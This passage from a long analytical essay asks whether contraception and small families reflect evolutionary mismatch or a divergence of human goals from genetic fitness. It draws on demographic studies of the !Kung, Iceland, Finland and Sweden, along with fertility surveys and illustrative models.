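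Kanazawa also claims that modern men have difficulty distinguishing sex with contraception from sex without it, because their ancestors had no use for such an ability. This is implausible as a claim about what men believe. A man who buys condoms knows what they do and buys them for that reason, so he isn't making the kind of mistake the male jewel beetle may have made when it tried to mate with a bottle. The claim is more plausible if Kanazawa means that knowing a condom prevents conception does little to reduce a man's desire.

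### Fertility control before modern contraceptives

The contraceptive pill went on sale around 1960, but people had limited births long before. They withdrew before ejaculation, abstained from sex, breastfed for years, and killed or abandoned newborns. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates condom-like devices to at least 5,000 years ago, but cites no evidence.

Alvergne and Stevens (2021) point out in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* that fertility in Europe began to fall about two centuries before the pill. France was early even by European standards. The Washington Free Beacon's book review *Fewer Kids?* dates the French transition to smaller families to 1830 or earlier, before industrial production had spread through Europe. Historians generally think that French couples relied on withdrawal and abstinence. Both methods require self-control just when sexual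 desire is strongest, so these couples must have strongly wanted to avoid another child.

Alvergne and Stevens conclude that modern contraceptives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in fertility. On average, fertility is still high in sub-Saharan Africa, although women in many parts of the region can get modern contraceptives. This is evidence against the idea that people had large families only because they could not prevent births, and stopped as soon as they could. It is weaker evidence against mismatch explanations in general, since France in 1830 was also very different from the environments in which humans evolved. Fertility there may have fallen because of something new about French society rather than a new device.

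Infanticide is much older than any of these changes. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala collects examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide, often because the mother did not yet have a stable partner. A survey of foraging societies found that people were more willing to kill newborns where a mother would otherwise have to carry more than one small child from camp to camp.

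### Birth intervals among the !Kung

A mother who has another baby too soon after the last may lose the older child as well, so limiting births can increase the number of children she raises. The best-known test of this idea concerns the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. !Kung women typically gave birth about every four years and had four or five children. The anthropologist Richard Lee suggested that they had births so far apart because of the weight they had to carry. They gathered plant food on foot, walked about 2,400 km a year, and carried each child until it was about four. A woman who gave birth every two years would have had to carry two children as well as the food.

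Blurton Jones and Sibly (1978) turned this suggestion into a model in *Testing adaptiveness of culturally determined behaviour*. They calculated how much a woman would have to carry at different birth intervals, given the weight of her children and the food her family needed. The load rose steeply as the interval fell below four years, but longer intervals reduced it very little.

If mothers with heavier loads lose more children, an intermediate interval will leave the most survivors. A woman who can bear children for T years and gives birth every x years has about T / x births. If a fraction s(x) of her children survive, the number she raises is

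N = (T / x) × s(x).

The following figures show how the two effects can balance over twenty years. The survival rates are invented.

| Years between births | Births in twenty years | Share who survive | Children raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 75% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |

In *Bushman birth spacing* (1986), Blurton Jones tested the model on reproductive histories collected by the demographer Nancy Howell. Children died more often when births were close together, and the interval that left the most survivors was about four years, close to the usual interval. !Kung women nursed their babies several times an hour, and frequent nursing suppresses ovulation, so long intervals could follow without any planning.

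Later researchers questioned both the data and the general rule. Henry Harpending argued in 1994 that infertility, which sexually transmitted infections can cause, better explained low fertility among foragers such as the !Kung. If so, their small families were partly a result of disease. A child's death can also cause a short birth interval, because a mother whose baby dies stops nursing and conceives again sooner. Researchers have to exclude such cases before concluding that short intervals kill children.

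Strassmann and Gillespie (2002), in *Life-history theory, fertility and reproductive success in humans*, noted that earlier direct tests in humans had found no optimal number of births, because women who bore more children had more survivors. They did find an optimum among the Dogon, who farm in Mali, but it was 10.5 births, which left about four surviving children. The work on birth intervals therefore shows how spacing can raise fitness, but gives no reason to think that stopping at two children does. In a rich country nearly every child survives and few mothers walk long distances carrying a toddler, so the advantage that Blurton Jones described has almost disappeared. Parents might still gain descendants by providing better for fewer children, but that would need separate evidence.

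Some women still use modern contraceptives to space births. Alvergne and Stevens report that this is common in high-fertility African populations, and that women in rural Gambia use contraception to recover between births and strengthen their bodies for later ones. In several populations, the first women to adopt contraception already had many children for their age. The benefit to children is less clear, since contraceptive use did not improve child survival among the Arsi Oromo of Ethiopia.

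### Sotala's claim that contraception broke no link

Sotala uses the history of infanticide to argue that contraception did not break any link between human motives and reproduction. He was replying to writers on artificial intelligence, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who list contraception among the inventions that separated human behaviour from fitness. According to Sotala, sexual desire was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody wants to look after it. People have always had separate desires to have children and to protect them, and have weighed these against their other desires. Foragers, whose children are a burden for many years, have preferred smaller families than farmers, whose children can work. Modern people may be weighing the same desires in circumstances that again favour small families.

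He is right that most people want children for their own sake. He cites a poll in which only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. But the number of children matters for fitness too. A couple who want two children and stop there will leave fewer descendants than a couple who also want two but have five because they cannot reliably prevent pregnancy.

Infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception. A woman must first go through pregnancy and birth, and may then have to overcome a taboo and her own attachment to the baby. Most Aché newborns lived, even though the Aché were unusually direct about killing those they did not want. Contraception works before there is a baby to become attached to. A woman with two children might not want a third, but would love one if it arrived. In the ancestral environment, her sexual desire would probably have led to a third baby, and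 attachment would have led her to keep it. With a contraceptive implant, she can have the same desires, including the same wish for children, and weigh them in the same way, but she stays at two because sex no longer leads to another birth.

Unintended pregnancies show that sexual desire still causes many conceptions by itself. In *Unintended pregnancy and abortion by income, region, and the legal status of abortion*, Bearak, Popinchalk and colleagues (2020) estimated that 121 million unintended pregnancies occurred worldwide each year between 2015 and 2019, nearly half of all pregnancies. This includes pregnancies that came too early as well as those the woman did not want at all. Such numbers suggest that sexual desire is more than a minor cause of reproduction. However, 61% of these pregnancies ended in abortion, which supports Sotala's point that people go on deciding whether to have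 a child after they have conceived.

Women's reasons for stopping contraception also complicate his picture of people weighing their desires. Some stop because they want to conceive, but Alvergne and Stevens report that about one in five women who have used a modern method stop while they still want to delay or avoid pregnancy. Side effects and health worries are the most common reasons, well ahead of cost, availability or a partner's wishes. A woman who stops taking the pill because it makes her ill may well have a baby without having decided that she wants one. Birth rates are therefore an unreliable measure of how much people want children compared with other things.

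In the comments on Sotala's essay, a reader objected that old drives can persist while their effect on reproduction changes drastically. Sotala agreed, and said he was rejecting the stronger claim that people now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured. Contraception is consistent with both positions, because people still want sex and children, but these desires now produce fewer births.

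### Spacing births and avoiding them altogether

Sexual desire raised fitness in the ancestral environment, and people who use contraception still get the sex they desire. They also know how contraception affects their reproduction, since that is why they use it. Dieters need willpower or a drug to resist hunger, but most people can easily stop using contraception by throwing away the condoms, stopping the pill or having an implant removed. Many do so only when they want a child.

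Suppose a couple in a rich country want two children and use contraception to space them four years apart instead of two. They will probably still have both, so the delay reduces their fitness only slightly unless it leaves them too old to conceive the second. Where closely spaced babies often die, the delay might even increase the number of children they raise. There may be no fitness failure here for either mismatch or a divergent goal to explain. The couple stop using contraception because they want another child to bring up.

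A man who has a vasectomy at 28 and never has children is a much clearer case of low fitness. If he would otherwise have had two children, he would have to help his full siblings have four extra children to make up for them, which is unlikely. The operation does not weaken his sexual desire, and he can satisfy it without worrying about pregnancy. If he understood the decision and remains content with it, he resembles Marta in the invented village, who knew what the doll did and preferred to keep it. He has a divergent goal, and his desire for sex is also mismatched, because it would probably have made him a father in the ancestral environment.

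If he later regrets the operation and pays a surgeon to reverse it, his case is closer to that of Ines, who had always wanted a family, because he too would most likely want a child he could raise. People can also raise their fitness by failing to do what they intended. A woman who stops taking the pill because of its side effects, and then has a baby she did not want, may leave more descendants than if her plan had worked.

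## Small families: whether fewer, better-provided children leave more descendants

A couple who use contraception to stop at two children might have more grandchildren than if they had raised five children less well, because the two might grow up healthier, richer and more attractive as partners. The small family would then not be a fitness failure, so counting a couple's children is not enough to show whether they have given up fitness.

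Evolutionary biologists have taken seriously the possibility that fewer, better-provided children leave more descendants, because it would explain why fertility falls when resources are plentiful. Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, point out that birds and mammals usually breed more when they have more resources. But over the past two hundred years, people in one country after another have become richer and begun to limit their families to about two children. According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, researchers who measured wealth as food energy often found that richer people had more children, while results from populations with market economies are mixed.

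### The trade-off between number and provision

The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds do not lay more eggs because parents can find only so much food, so the usual clutch size should be the one that leaves the most surviving young. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe how biologists tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. In some species, parents with the natural number of chicks raised the most young, but in others, parents with enlarged broods raised more. Kestrels with enlarged broods also raised more young that year, but they were less likely to survive to breed again, so their lifetime fitness fell.

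The same reasoning can be written as a formula for human parents. Suppose a couple have R units of resources and divide them equally among n children. Each child's share is x = R / n, and g(x) is the number of children that a child with this share can expect to have. The couple's expected number of grandchildren is

W = n × g(R / n).

Because n equals R / x, this is the same as

W = R × g(x) / x.

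The couple therefore do best with the share that yields the most grandchildren per unit of R, and that share does not depend on how much they have. If R doubles and nothing else changes, the best number of children also doubles. Greater wealth should therefore by itself lead to larger families. The best number falls only if g changes so that badly provided children do much worse than before.

In this invented example, a couple have 12 units to divide among their children. In a valley where land is free, even a child with a small share can marry, but in a valley where all the land is owned, a child who inherits too little of it is likely to stay single.

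| Children | Share of each | Grandchildren where land is free | Grandchildren where land is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 × 1.5 = 9.0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 × 2.0 = 8.0 | 4 × 1.5 = 6.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 | 3 × 2.2 = 6.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 | 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 |

Where land is scarce, the number of children that gives a couple the most grandchildren falls from six to three, even though the couple are no poorer. Parents there who stop at three have more than twice as many grandchildren as neighbours with six.

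Parents deciding whether to have another child cannot know how many grandchildren will follow, so they have to rely on a proxy, such as a child's standing in the community. Suppose that for many generations the number of grandchildren rose in proportion to children's standing, and that selection favoured parents who tried to maximise their children's combined standing. Their descendants then move to a city, where each extra unit spent on schooling raises a child's standing by more than the last, but everyone has about 1.8 children whatever their standing.

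| Children | Share of each | Standing of each child | Combined standing | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 90 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 70 | 140 | 3.6 |

A couple in the city will choose to have two children because this gives the highest combined standing. They will have 3.6 grandchildren, a third of the number they could have had with six children.

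Both couples limit their families for the sake of their children, but this does not establish whether small families raise fitness. That depends on how much having more siblings reduces the number of children each child goes on to have. Having three children instead of two leaves the parents with fewer grandchildren only if that number falls by more than a third, and having four instead of two does so only if it falls by more than half.

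### Hypotheses about parental investment

Biologists use "parental investment" to mean whatever parents give one child at the expense of other children, present or future. Under several of the evolutionary hypotheses about fertility decline in Colleran's overview, parents have small families in order to invest more in each child. These hypotheses differ on whether doing so still raises fitness.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, think that having fewer, better-provided children left more descendants only in the past. They use the term "embodied capital" for the strength, skill and knowledge a person builds up. Foraging takes a long time to learn. Children in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, and adults do not reach their peak at getting the most difficult foods until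 their mid-thirties. Selection should therefore have favoured parents who invested more in a child when learning was more beneficial. These parents did not need to plan the size of their families, because a mother's body was soon ready to conceive again once she was well fed and had stopped nursing.

A higher salary has no such effect on a woman who already has enough to eat. But in a wage economy, more schooling can keep raising a child's income long after the child has enough food, and parents who respond to this spend more on each child and want fewer. Kaplan and colleagues add that falling child mortality strengthens the effect. A child who is almost certain to grow up costs more on average than one who may die at two, and spending on its education is less likely to be wasted.

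A related hypothesis is that parents can leave more descendants by having fewer children when those children depend on inherited wealth. In some farming and herding societies, including several that anthropologists studied in Kenya in the 1980s and 1990s, children need land or livestock to marry. Parents who divide a herd or scarce land among too many sons may therefore end up with fewer grandchildren. Colleran classes the modern practice of limiting family size to preserve wealth as maladaptive, because people can now accumulate wealth without limit and no longer need so much of it to have children.

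Other hypotheses propose that small families are adaptive today because they leave more descendants in the long run. Parents who concentrate their wealth on a few children may protect their descendants from falling to the bottom of society, where many people fail to reproduce. If there is a famine or an economic collapse every few generations, rich lineages might survive while poor ones die out. However, the advantage would have to be enormous. If everyone in one lineage has two children and everyone in another has three, after four generations the lineages have 16 and 81 members. A disaster would have to kill 65 of the 81 and none of the 16 just to make them equal. Colleran reports that theorists have found it extremely difficult to build models in which late-breeding lineages with few children replace early-breeding lineages with many. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies,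 Part I* notes that many of the early studies of this idea were theoretical and did not examine how people behave.

According to the last of these hypotheses, parents have extra children as insurance against some dying. If each child has a three-in-four chance of growing up, and deaths are independent, a mother of two has a one-in-sixteen chance of losing both. If 99% of children survive, a mother of one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing her child. Colleran classes this hypothesis as adaptive too, since parents have extra children when survival is uncertain and fewer when it is not. It explains why parents can now safely stop at one or two. But another child can only lower the risk of being left with none, so a small family would raise fitness only if the extra child did serious harm to the others.

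### Iceland before the fall in fertility

In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) used a genealogical database of the Icelandic population to study 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919. For each additional full sibling, people had about 0.07 fewer children and lived about nine months less on average. Siblings also tended to have similar numbers of children (r = 0.19), whereas parents and children did not (r = 0.00). Genes alone would have made the two correlations similar, since siblings share as many genes with each other as with a parent. Lynch concludes that what parents provided affected their children's reproduction.

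The reduction of 0.07 children per sibling was far too small for smaller families to produce more grandchildren. People with two siblings had 2.51 children on average, so a family of three produced about 7.5 grandchildren. People with eight siblings had 2.23, so a family of nine produced about 20. In Lynch's figures, the total keeps rising up to families of eleven, the largest he lists separately. The real effect of a sibling may have been even smaller than 0.07 children because, as with short birth intervals among the !Kung, a child's death can lead to another birth.

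Fertility in Iceland did not fall until after the Second World War, so these figures provide little evidence about modern families, but they are relevant to what selection favoured before then. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) also report evidence of a trade-off, from a study of three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude from the wider literature that such trade-offs were mostly weak before the transition to low fertility. In most of the populations they review, mothers who bore more children lost a larger share of them but still had more survivors, and the Dogon are the only exception.

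Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that many children died of infections or in disasters that extra care could not have prevented, and that older siblings could look after younger ones and later become their allies. They do accept that the trade-off between having more children and providing more for each one shaped the human body. Women usually bear one child at a time after a long pregnancy, and are less likely to conceive while nursing. Because these features already limited how fast women had children, there may have been little selection for a wish to stop early so that each child could have more.

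### Finland during the transition

Liu and colleagues studied 1,947 mothers from three Finnish parishes whose first children were born between 1880 and 1979, a period that covers the whole fall in fertility. Mothers who started in the 1880s had 5.3 children on average. Of these children, 73% lived to 15 and 37% had children of their own, so mothers averaged about two children who reproduced. Mothers who started in the 1950s had 2.4 children on average, but 83% of these reproduced, so the average was again about two.

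Later mothers would probably have had better food and medicine however many children they bore, which may help explain why smaller families do not seem to have reduced these women's number of descendants. Testing the effect of family size therefore requires comparing mothers who lived at the same time. Within each decade, those who had more children generally also had more children who reproduced, and the relationship was roughly linear for families of fewer than ten. Liu and colleagues found no general tendency for children from larger families to be less likely to survive or reproduce. However, they had complete records of which children reproduced for only a third of the mothers, and had to leave the 1960s and 1970s out of this part of the analysis.

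They also tested the insurance hypothesis. In the 1880s a mother needed about four children to have a more than 95% chance that at least one would reach age 15. This is more than the calculation assuming independent deaths implies, presumably because some families were much unhealthier than others. By the 1900s three children were enough, but average family size did not fall to about three until the 1930s. Fertility therefore fell some time after child survival improved, and never so low that an average mother ran a high risk of losing all her children. This fits the idea that women wanted to be confident of raising at least one child. It doesn't show that they had the number of children that would leave the most descendants, and the comparisons within each decade suggest that they did not.

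### Albuquerque and Sweden

In 1995 Hillard Kaplan and his co-workers published one of the first direct tests in a modern population. They collected family histories from about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to see whether men from small families had made up for their parents' low fertility by having more children themselves. These men had not, although men with fewer siblings had more education and higher incomes. Later comparisons using records of American military personnel and German physicians gave similar results. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, object that such samples may not be representative and that the Albuquerque study included no women. The early studies also followed families for only one generation, so they could not rule out a benefit in later generations.

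Goodman and colleagues studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace their descendants to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children each person's parents had had and the occupation of the head of the household. By 2009, nearly all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, along with many of the great-grandchildren.

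Small families had the social benefits that parents hope for. After adjustment for the parents' social position and several other factors, people from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. Most of these advantages were still detectable but weaker in the cohort's children and grandchildren. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education in the cohort itself but only 0.3% among the grandchildren.

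The benefits were largest in families that were already well off. One possible reason is that the Swedish state paid for ordinary schooling whatever the size of the family, so siblings competed mainly for extras such as private tuition, which only richer parents could buy. British mothers' accounts fit this pattern. Lawson and Mace (2010) found in *Optimizing Modern Family Size* that mothers with low incomes and little education reported the greatest economic cost from having a second child, but richer and better-educated mothers reported the greatest cost from each child after that.

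None of this led to more descendants in Sweden. People from small families were no more likely to have children and grandchildren who survived, married and reproduced. To compare long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have at 2009 birth and death rates. They multiplied each figure by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member (a quarter for a grandchild) and added up the results. A woman with two grandchildren who could each expect 1.8 children, and no other descendants who might still reproduce, would score 2 × 1.8 × ¼, or 0.9.

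This score rose in nearly a straight line with number of children (correlation 0.84), over the whole range and among people from both richer and poorer homes. If an intermediate number were best, the score would have risen and then fallen. The cohort averaged 1.7 children each, so most of them had far fewer than would have maximized their fitness.

Well-off families also had children later, so a count of their descendants at a given date can be misleading. By 2009, people from better-off homes had about as many grandchildren as others with the same number of children, but fewer great-grandchildren, because many of their great-grandchildren had not been born yet. Having children earlier increases a lineage's share of a growing population. But Goodman and colleagues point out that if two lineages each have fewer than two children per couple, the one with shorter generations dies out sooner.

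### Whether the tests could have missed a benefit

Couples in these families who were healthy or had helpful relatives may have been able to raise more children and also provide well for each of them, so a comparison between families would hide part of the harm that an extra child does to its siblings' prospects. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder consider this a serious problem for studies of humans, because researchers cannot change family size experimentally, as biologists do with birds by moving chicks between nests. Parents who like large families may also pass on that preference, which would partly offset the harm that crowding does to their children's prospects.

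A couple with four children would have had more grandchildren by stopping at two only if those two had, on average, more than twice as many children as they would have had in the larger family. Nothing in the Swedish data suggests an effect close to that size. Nearly every child in a rich country now survives, and most can later afford to have at least one or two children of their own, so it is hard to see how extra wealth could double the number they have.

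A benefit that appears only after ten generations, or only in a great disaster, would not have shown up in any of these studies. The Swedish cohort had its children in the mid-twentieth century, in a country with an unusually generous welfare state, and it will be decades before anyone can count the grandchildren of people who are having small families today. Colleran, writing in 2016, knew of no evidence that families with few children were turning their advantages into more descendants. *When parental care hurts* (Lawson and Chen, 2025) still describes heavy investment in a few children as maladaptive for the parents' fitness. On the present evidence, modern small families lower fitness, and better provision for each child does not make up for having fewer.

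### Overparenting

If parents respond to rising returns that never level off, they may keep adding care after it has stopped doing any good. Lawson and Chen argue that some now do. In a comparison of 11 rich countries, mothers' time on direct childcare, such as reading to children or helping with homework, rose from 54 to 104 minutes a day between 1965 and 2012, and fathers' time rose from 16 to 59 minutes. Families became smaller over the same period, so time per child rose even more. In the United States, fewer than half of people aged 18 to 34 say they are financially independent of their parents.

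Lawson and Chen use "overparenting" for care that is intensive and wrong for the child's age, such as solving a small child's every problem and keeping her from all risks, or telephoning a student's professors. Recent reviews associate such behaviour with anxiety, depression and low confidence in the children, including after they have grown up. The direction of cause is uncertain, since an anxious child may lead her parents to intervene more. Lawson and Chen describe a cycle in which the child's anxiety and the parents' intervention make each other worse. The harm seems to be greater in the United States than in China, where people may see close parental involvement as more normal.

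They call overparenting a mismatch and suggest several changes that encourage it. Fewer children now die of causes that parents cannot control, jobs require more skill, families pass on more wealth, and fewer relatives help with childcare. It is less clear whether overparenting is a mismatch in the sense of lowering fitness. Intensive care can lower the parents' fitness by leaving them with the time and money for fewer children. Lawson and Chen say nobody has yet investigated whether overparenting also causes the overprotected child to have fewer children later. As with obesity, the evidence of harm concerns well-being.

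### What parents seek for their children

The desire to provide for one's children almost certainly raised fitness in the ancestral environment. Human infants die without care, and the Icelandic records suggest that parental provision still affected how many children people had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Our ancestors are less likely to have raised their fitness by having fewer children to provide better for each. Where food, nursing and infant deaths largely determined family size, the wish for successful children mostly affected how parents treated the children they had, but contraception lets that wish affect how many they have.

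Parents in rich countries who want their children to do well usually get what they want. The Swedish parents who had one or two children had children with better marks and higher incomes. Parental investment can be said to fail at its goal only if that goal was fitness. If the goal is a child who does well, parental investment achieves it more reliably today than it ever did, and fitness is lost because a child's success no longer adds to the number of descendants as it once did.

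Few parents would change their minds on learning this. They already know, without the Swedish register data, that people with five children tend to have more grandchildren than people with two. Most couples who are still young enough could also have more children if they stopped using contraception. Couples who decide against a third child so that they can pay for the first two to go to university have weighed what they care about, which probably didn't include how many descendants they will have in 2100.

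By contrast, the overprotective mother of an anxious son wanted him to become capable and independent, and her care may have prevented it. If she believed that, she would have a reason to leave him alone more, for the sake of his happiness. Another mother may have urged her daughter through medical school and then find at seventy that she has no grandchildren and misses having one to hold. She resembles Ines from the invented village if she had always expected grandchildren and would have acted differently had she known she would have none.

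## Wanted and achieved numbers of children

A woman with one child may have wanted only one, or she may have wanted three and been unable to have more. In either case, she will probably leave fewer descendants than she could have, since better provision for a few children does not make up for having fewer. But she has failed to get what she wanted only if she wanted three. Choosing between mismatch and a divergent goal as explanations therefore requires knowing how many children people want as well as how many they have.

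### Dividing the shortfall

Let N be the number of children that would maximise a woman's fitness, D the number she wants and A the number she has. Then

N − A = (N − D) + (D − A).

N − D can be called the preference gap and D − A the achievement gap. In an invented example of a rich country, N averages 8, D 2.2 and A 1.6. The preference gap is then 5.8 children and the achievement gap 0.6, for a total shortfall of 6.4. If women faced no obstacles to having children, they would have 0.6 more each on average and would still be 5.8 short of the number that maximises fitness.

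The preference gap suggests a divergent goal, because people who want two children and have two are achieving something other than fitness. The achievement gap suggests that obstacles keep people from having the number of children they want, although that goal also differs from fitness.

Nobody knows N for a modern population. In the Swedish registers, long-term fitness kept rising over the whole range of family sizes, so N may be higher than 8. But even if N were only 5, the preference gap would be 2.8, still more than four times the achievement gap.

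The achievement gap can also be negative. *The real fertility crisis* (2025), a report by the United Nations Population Fund, describes three generations of a family in Bihar, India. Saraswati Devi, 64, had five sons by age 30 and says she would now choose fewer. Her daughter-in-law Anita wanted one or two children and had six. Anita's daughter Pooja, 26, has one child and plans to stop at two. If N is 8 and both Anita and Pooja wanted two, Anita had a preference gap of 6 and an achievement gap of −4, so she fell short of maximum fitness by only 2. Pooja will fall short by 6 if her plan works. One family cannot represent India, but it shows how births can fall steeply even if people want the same number of children.

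### Fertility rates and stated ideals

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if birth rates at each age stayed as they were in a given year. According to UNFPA, the world average has fallen from 5 in 1950 to 2.25. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run if few people die young and migration is small. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) reports that two thirds of the world's people now live where the rate is below that level.

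South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman in 2024. India's is about 2, and Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* describes Nigeria's as high. The European Union's rate was 1.38 in 2023, and Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026) reported a new low.

The United States had about 53 births per 1,000 women of reproductive age in 2025, according to provisional federal data (McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby, 2026). If women were spread evenly over the thirty years from 15 to 44, this would imply a total fertility rate of about 1.6 (0.053 × 30).

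People in most of these places say they want more children than this. Pew Research Center's *Birth rates lag in Europe and the U.S.* describes a 2011 survey in which 57% of women in the European Union gave two as their own ideal number and 30% gave three or more. The Institute for Family Studies' *The ideal and reality in European family size* compares average ideals with birth rates in four countries. Its figures are about a decade old, but they show how the division works. The preference gap in this table again assumes that N is 8.

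| Country | Wanted | Achieved | Preference gap | Achievement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Spain | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Germany | about 2 | 1.4 | about 6 | about 0.6 |
| France | 2.5 | about 2 | 5.5 | about 0.5 |

Poland's achievement gap is twice France's, but their preference gaps are nearly the same. Obstacles may therefore explain much of the difference between European countries, but they explain little of how far any of these countries falls short of maximum fitness.

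The total fertility rate can make the achievement gap look too large when people are having children later. If every woman has two children but the average age at which women give birth rises by one year over a decade, some births are delayed until after the decade ends, and the rate drops to about 1.8 although no woman has a smaller family. Women in the United States are having children later, and Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that births to women over 30 limited the latest fall.

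Some postponed births never happen, however. Aitken (2024), in *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*, notes that women in most low-fertility countries now start a family in their early thirties, whereas women in hunter-gatherer societies had their first child at about 18 or 19. Human eggs lose much of their capacity to develop between the ages of 35 and 42. A woman who wants three children and has her first at 34 may therefore be unable to have the other two, leaving a permanent gap between the number she wanted and the number she had.

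### Reasons people give for falling short

UNFPA and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries for UNFPA's 2025 report. Among those aged 50 and over, 31% said they had fewer children than they would ideally have chosen, 12% said they had more, and 38% said they had the number they wanted. The others did not know or would not say. Among adults of reproductive age, 11% expected to have fewer than their ideal and 7% expected more, but 45% gave no definite answer.

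About 10,000 respondents who had children or wanted them also chose from a list of factors that had led them, or were likely to lead them, to have fewer than they initially desired. They could choose more than one. These are the answers for four of the countries and the average for all 14:

| Factor | South Korea | Sweden | United States | Nigeria | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial limitations | 58% | 19% | 38% | 32% | 39% |
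| Unemployment or job insecurity | 26% | 5% | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| Housing | 31% | 6% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| No suitable partner | 10% | 17% | 18% | 9% | 14% |
| Infertility or difficulty conceiving | 12% | 10% | 16% | 14% | 12% |

These percentages do not measure how many births each factor prevents. UNFPA also asked people who did not expect to fall short, which is why far more people named money than expected to have too few children. Some answers also describe a change in what people want. On average, 13% said they had decided they wanted fewer children. That decision lowers D and moves the shortfall from the achievement gap to the preference gap.

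Money is the hardest of these factors to interpret. Nigerians are much poorer than South Koreans and have several times as many children, yet fewer of them gave financial limitations as a reason. South Koreans who say they cannot afford a second child presumably mean they cannot afford to raise two in the way they think children should live. They could have the second child if they accepted a smaller flat and cheaper schooling for both. So the apparent obstacle is partly a preference for children who do well, the same kind of preference that leads parents to limit their families in the first place. Alison Gemmill, an epidemiologist interviewed by McPhillips and colleagues, said many future parents feel that raising a child takes much more time and money than it did twenty years ago.

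Infertility is a much clearer case of a defeated goal. Lack of a partner falls between the two. A fertility specialist told McPhillips and colleagues that most of her patients who freeze their eggs do so because they have not found the right partner and do not want to raise a child alone. These women want children and pay a lot to keep that possible, but they want a two-parent family more than they want a child on their own.

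Circumstances affect whether people carry out their plans to have children. Spéder and Bálint, in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe*, found that people who intended to have a child soon were more likely to have one where jobs were stable, inflation was low and the welfare state was strong. This is better evidence of real obstacles than a list of the reasons people give, because it compares what people intended with what they then did.

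### How reliable the wanted number is

The division depends on D, and people's answers about D vary with the question asked. *The meaning and measurement of unrealised fertility* (Broussard, 2026) applied four measures to a representative sample of American women aged 40 to 49. The measures were based on a woman's ideal family size, whether she still wanted a child, whether she intended to have one, and whether she would regret not having one. Depending on the measure, between 3.5% and 22.4% of the women had fewer children than they wanted.

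A woman's ideal number of children is the number she would choose without constraints, while her intended number already allows for her job, health and husband. If her ideal is three but she intends to have two because her flat is small, and she has two, her achievement gap is one measured against her ideal and zero measured against her intention. Intentions also move towards the actual number with age, so by 45 the gap between intended and actual numbers almost disappears, regardless of how many children she hoped for at 25.

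People's ideal family sizes also change. Broussard cites an American study in which almost a third of women changed their ideal within three years, and other research in which people's ideals rose as they had more children. A mother who wanted two children and had a third by accident may sincerely say at 50 that three was the right number, and a woman who wanted two and had one may come to prefer one. Asking people late in life therefore tends to hide cases where they had more or fewer children than they originally wanted, while asking them early counts a woman as having failed to get what she wanted even if she simply changed her mind.

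A recession can also change how many children people say they want. N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe* describes Italians' ideals as very stable, but its title refers to a decline elsewhere. If couples facing unemployment lower their ideal from two children to one, and then have one, the gap between wanted and achieved numbers closes without any more births. Unemployment still limits their family size, but it now does so by reducing the number of children they want.

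Social norms may matter more than any of this. Broussard notes that an ideal of two is nearly universal among women in Europe and the United States. Women with very different lives are unlikely to all arrive at the same number independently, so some of them may be describing a normal family rather than what they want. If a woman who says "two" would be content with one, her achievement gap is smaller than it appears in surveys and her preference gap is larger. These uncertainties could shift the boundary between the gaps by perhaps one child, which is much less than the difference between wanting two children and wanting eight.

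### A desire for children apart from sexual desire

Most people want children. In 2025 and 2026 UNFPA surveyed 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries, and two children was the most common ideal in five of the seven regional groups. Larger ideals were more common in the two groups covering sub-Saharan Africa. UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) reports that among childless respondents aged 35 to 39, 79% of men and 72% of women wanted to become parents. The sample does not represent any country's population, according to UNFPA's *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026).

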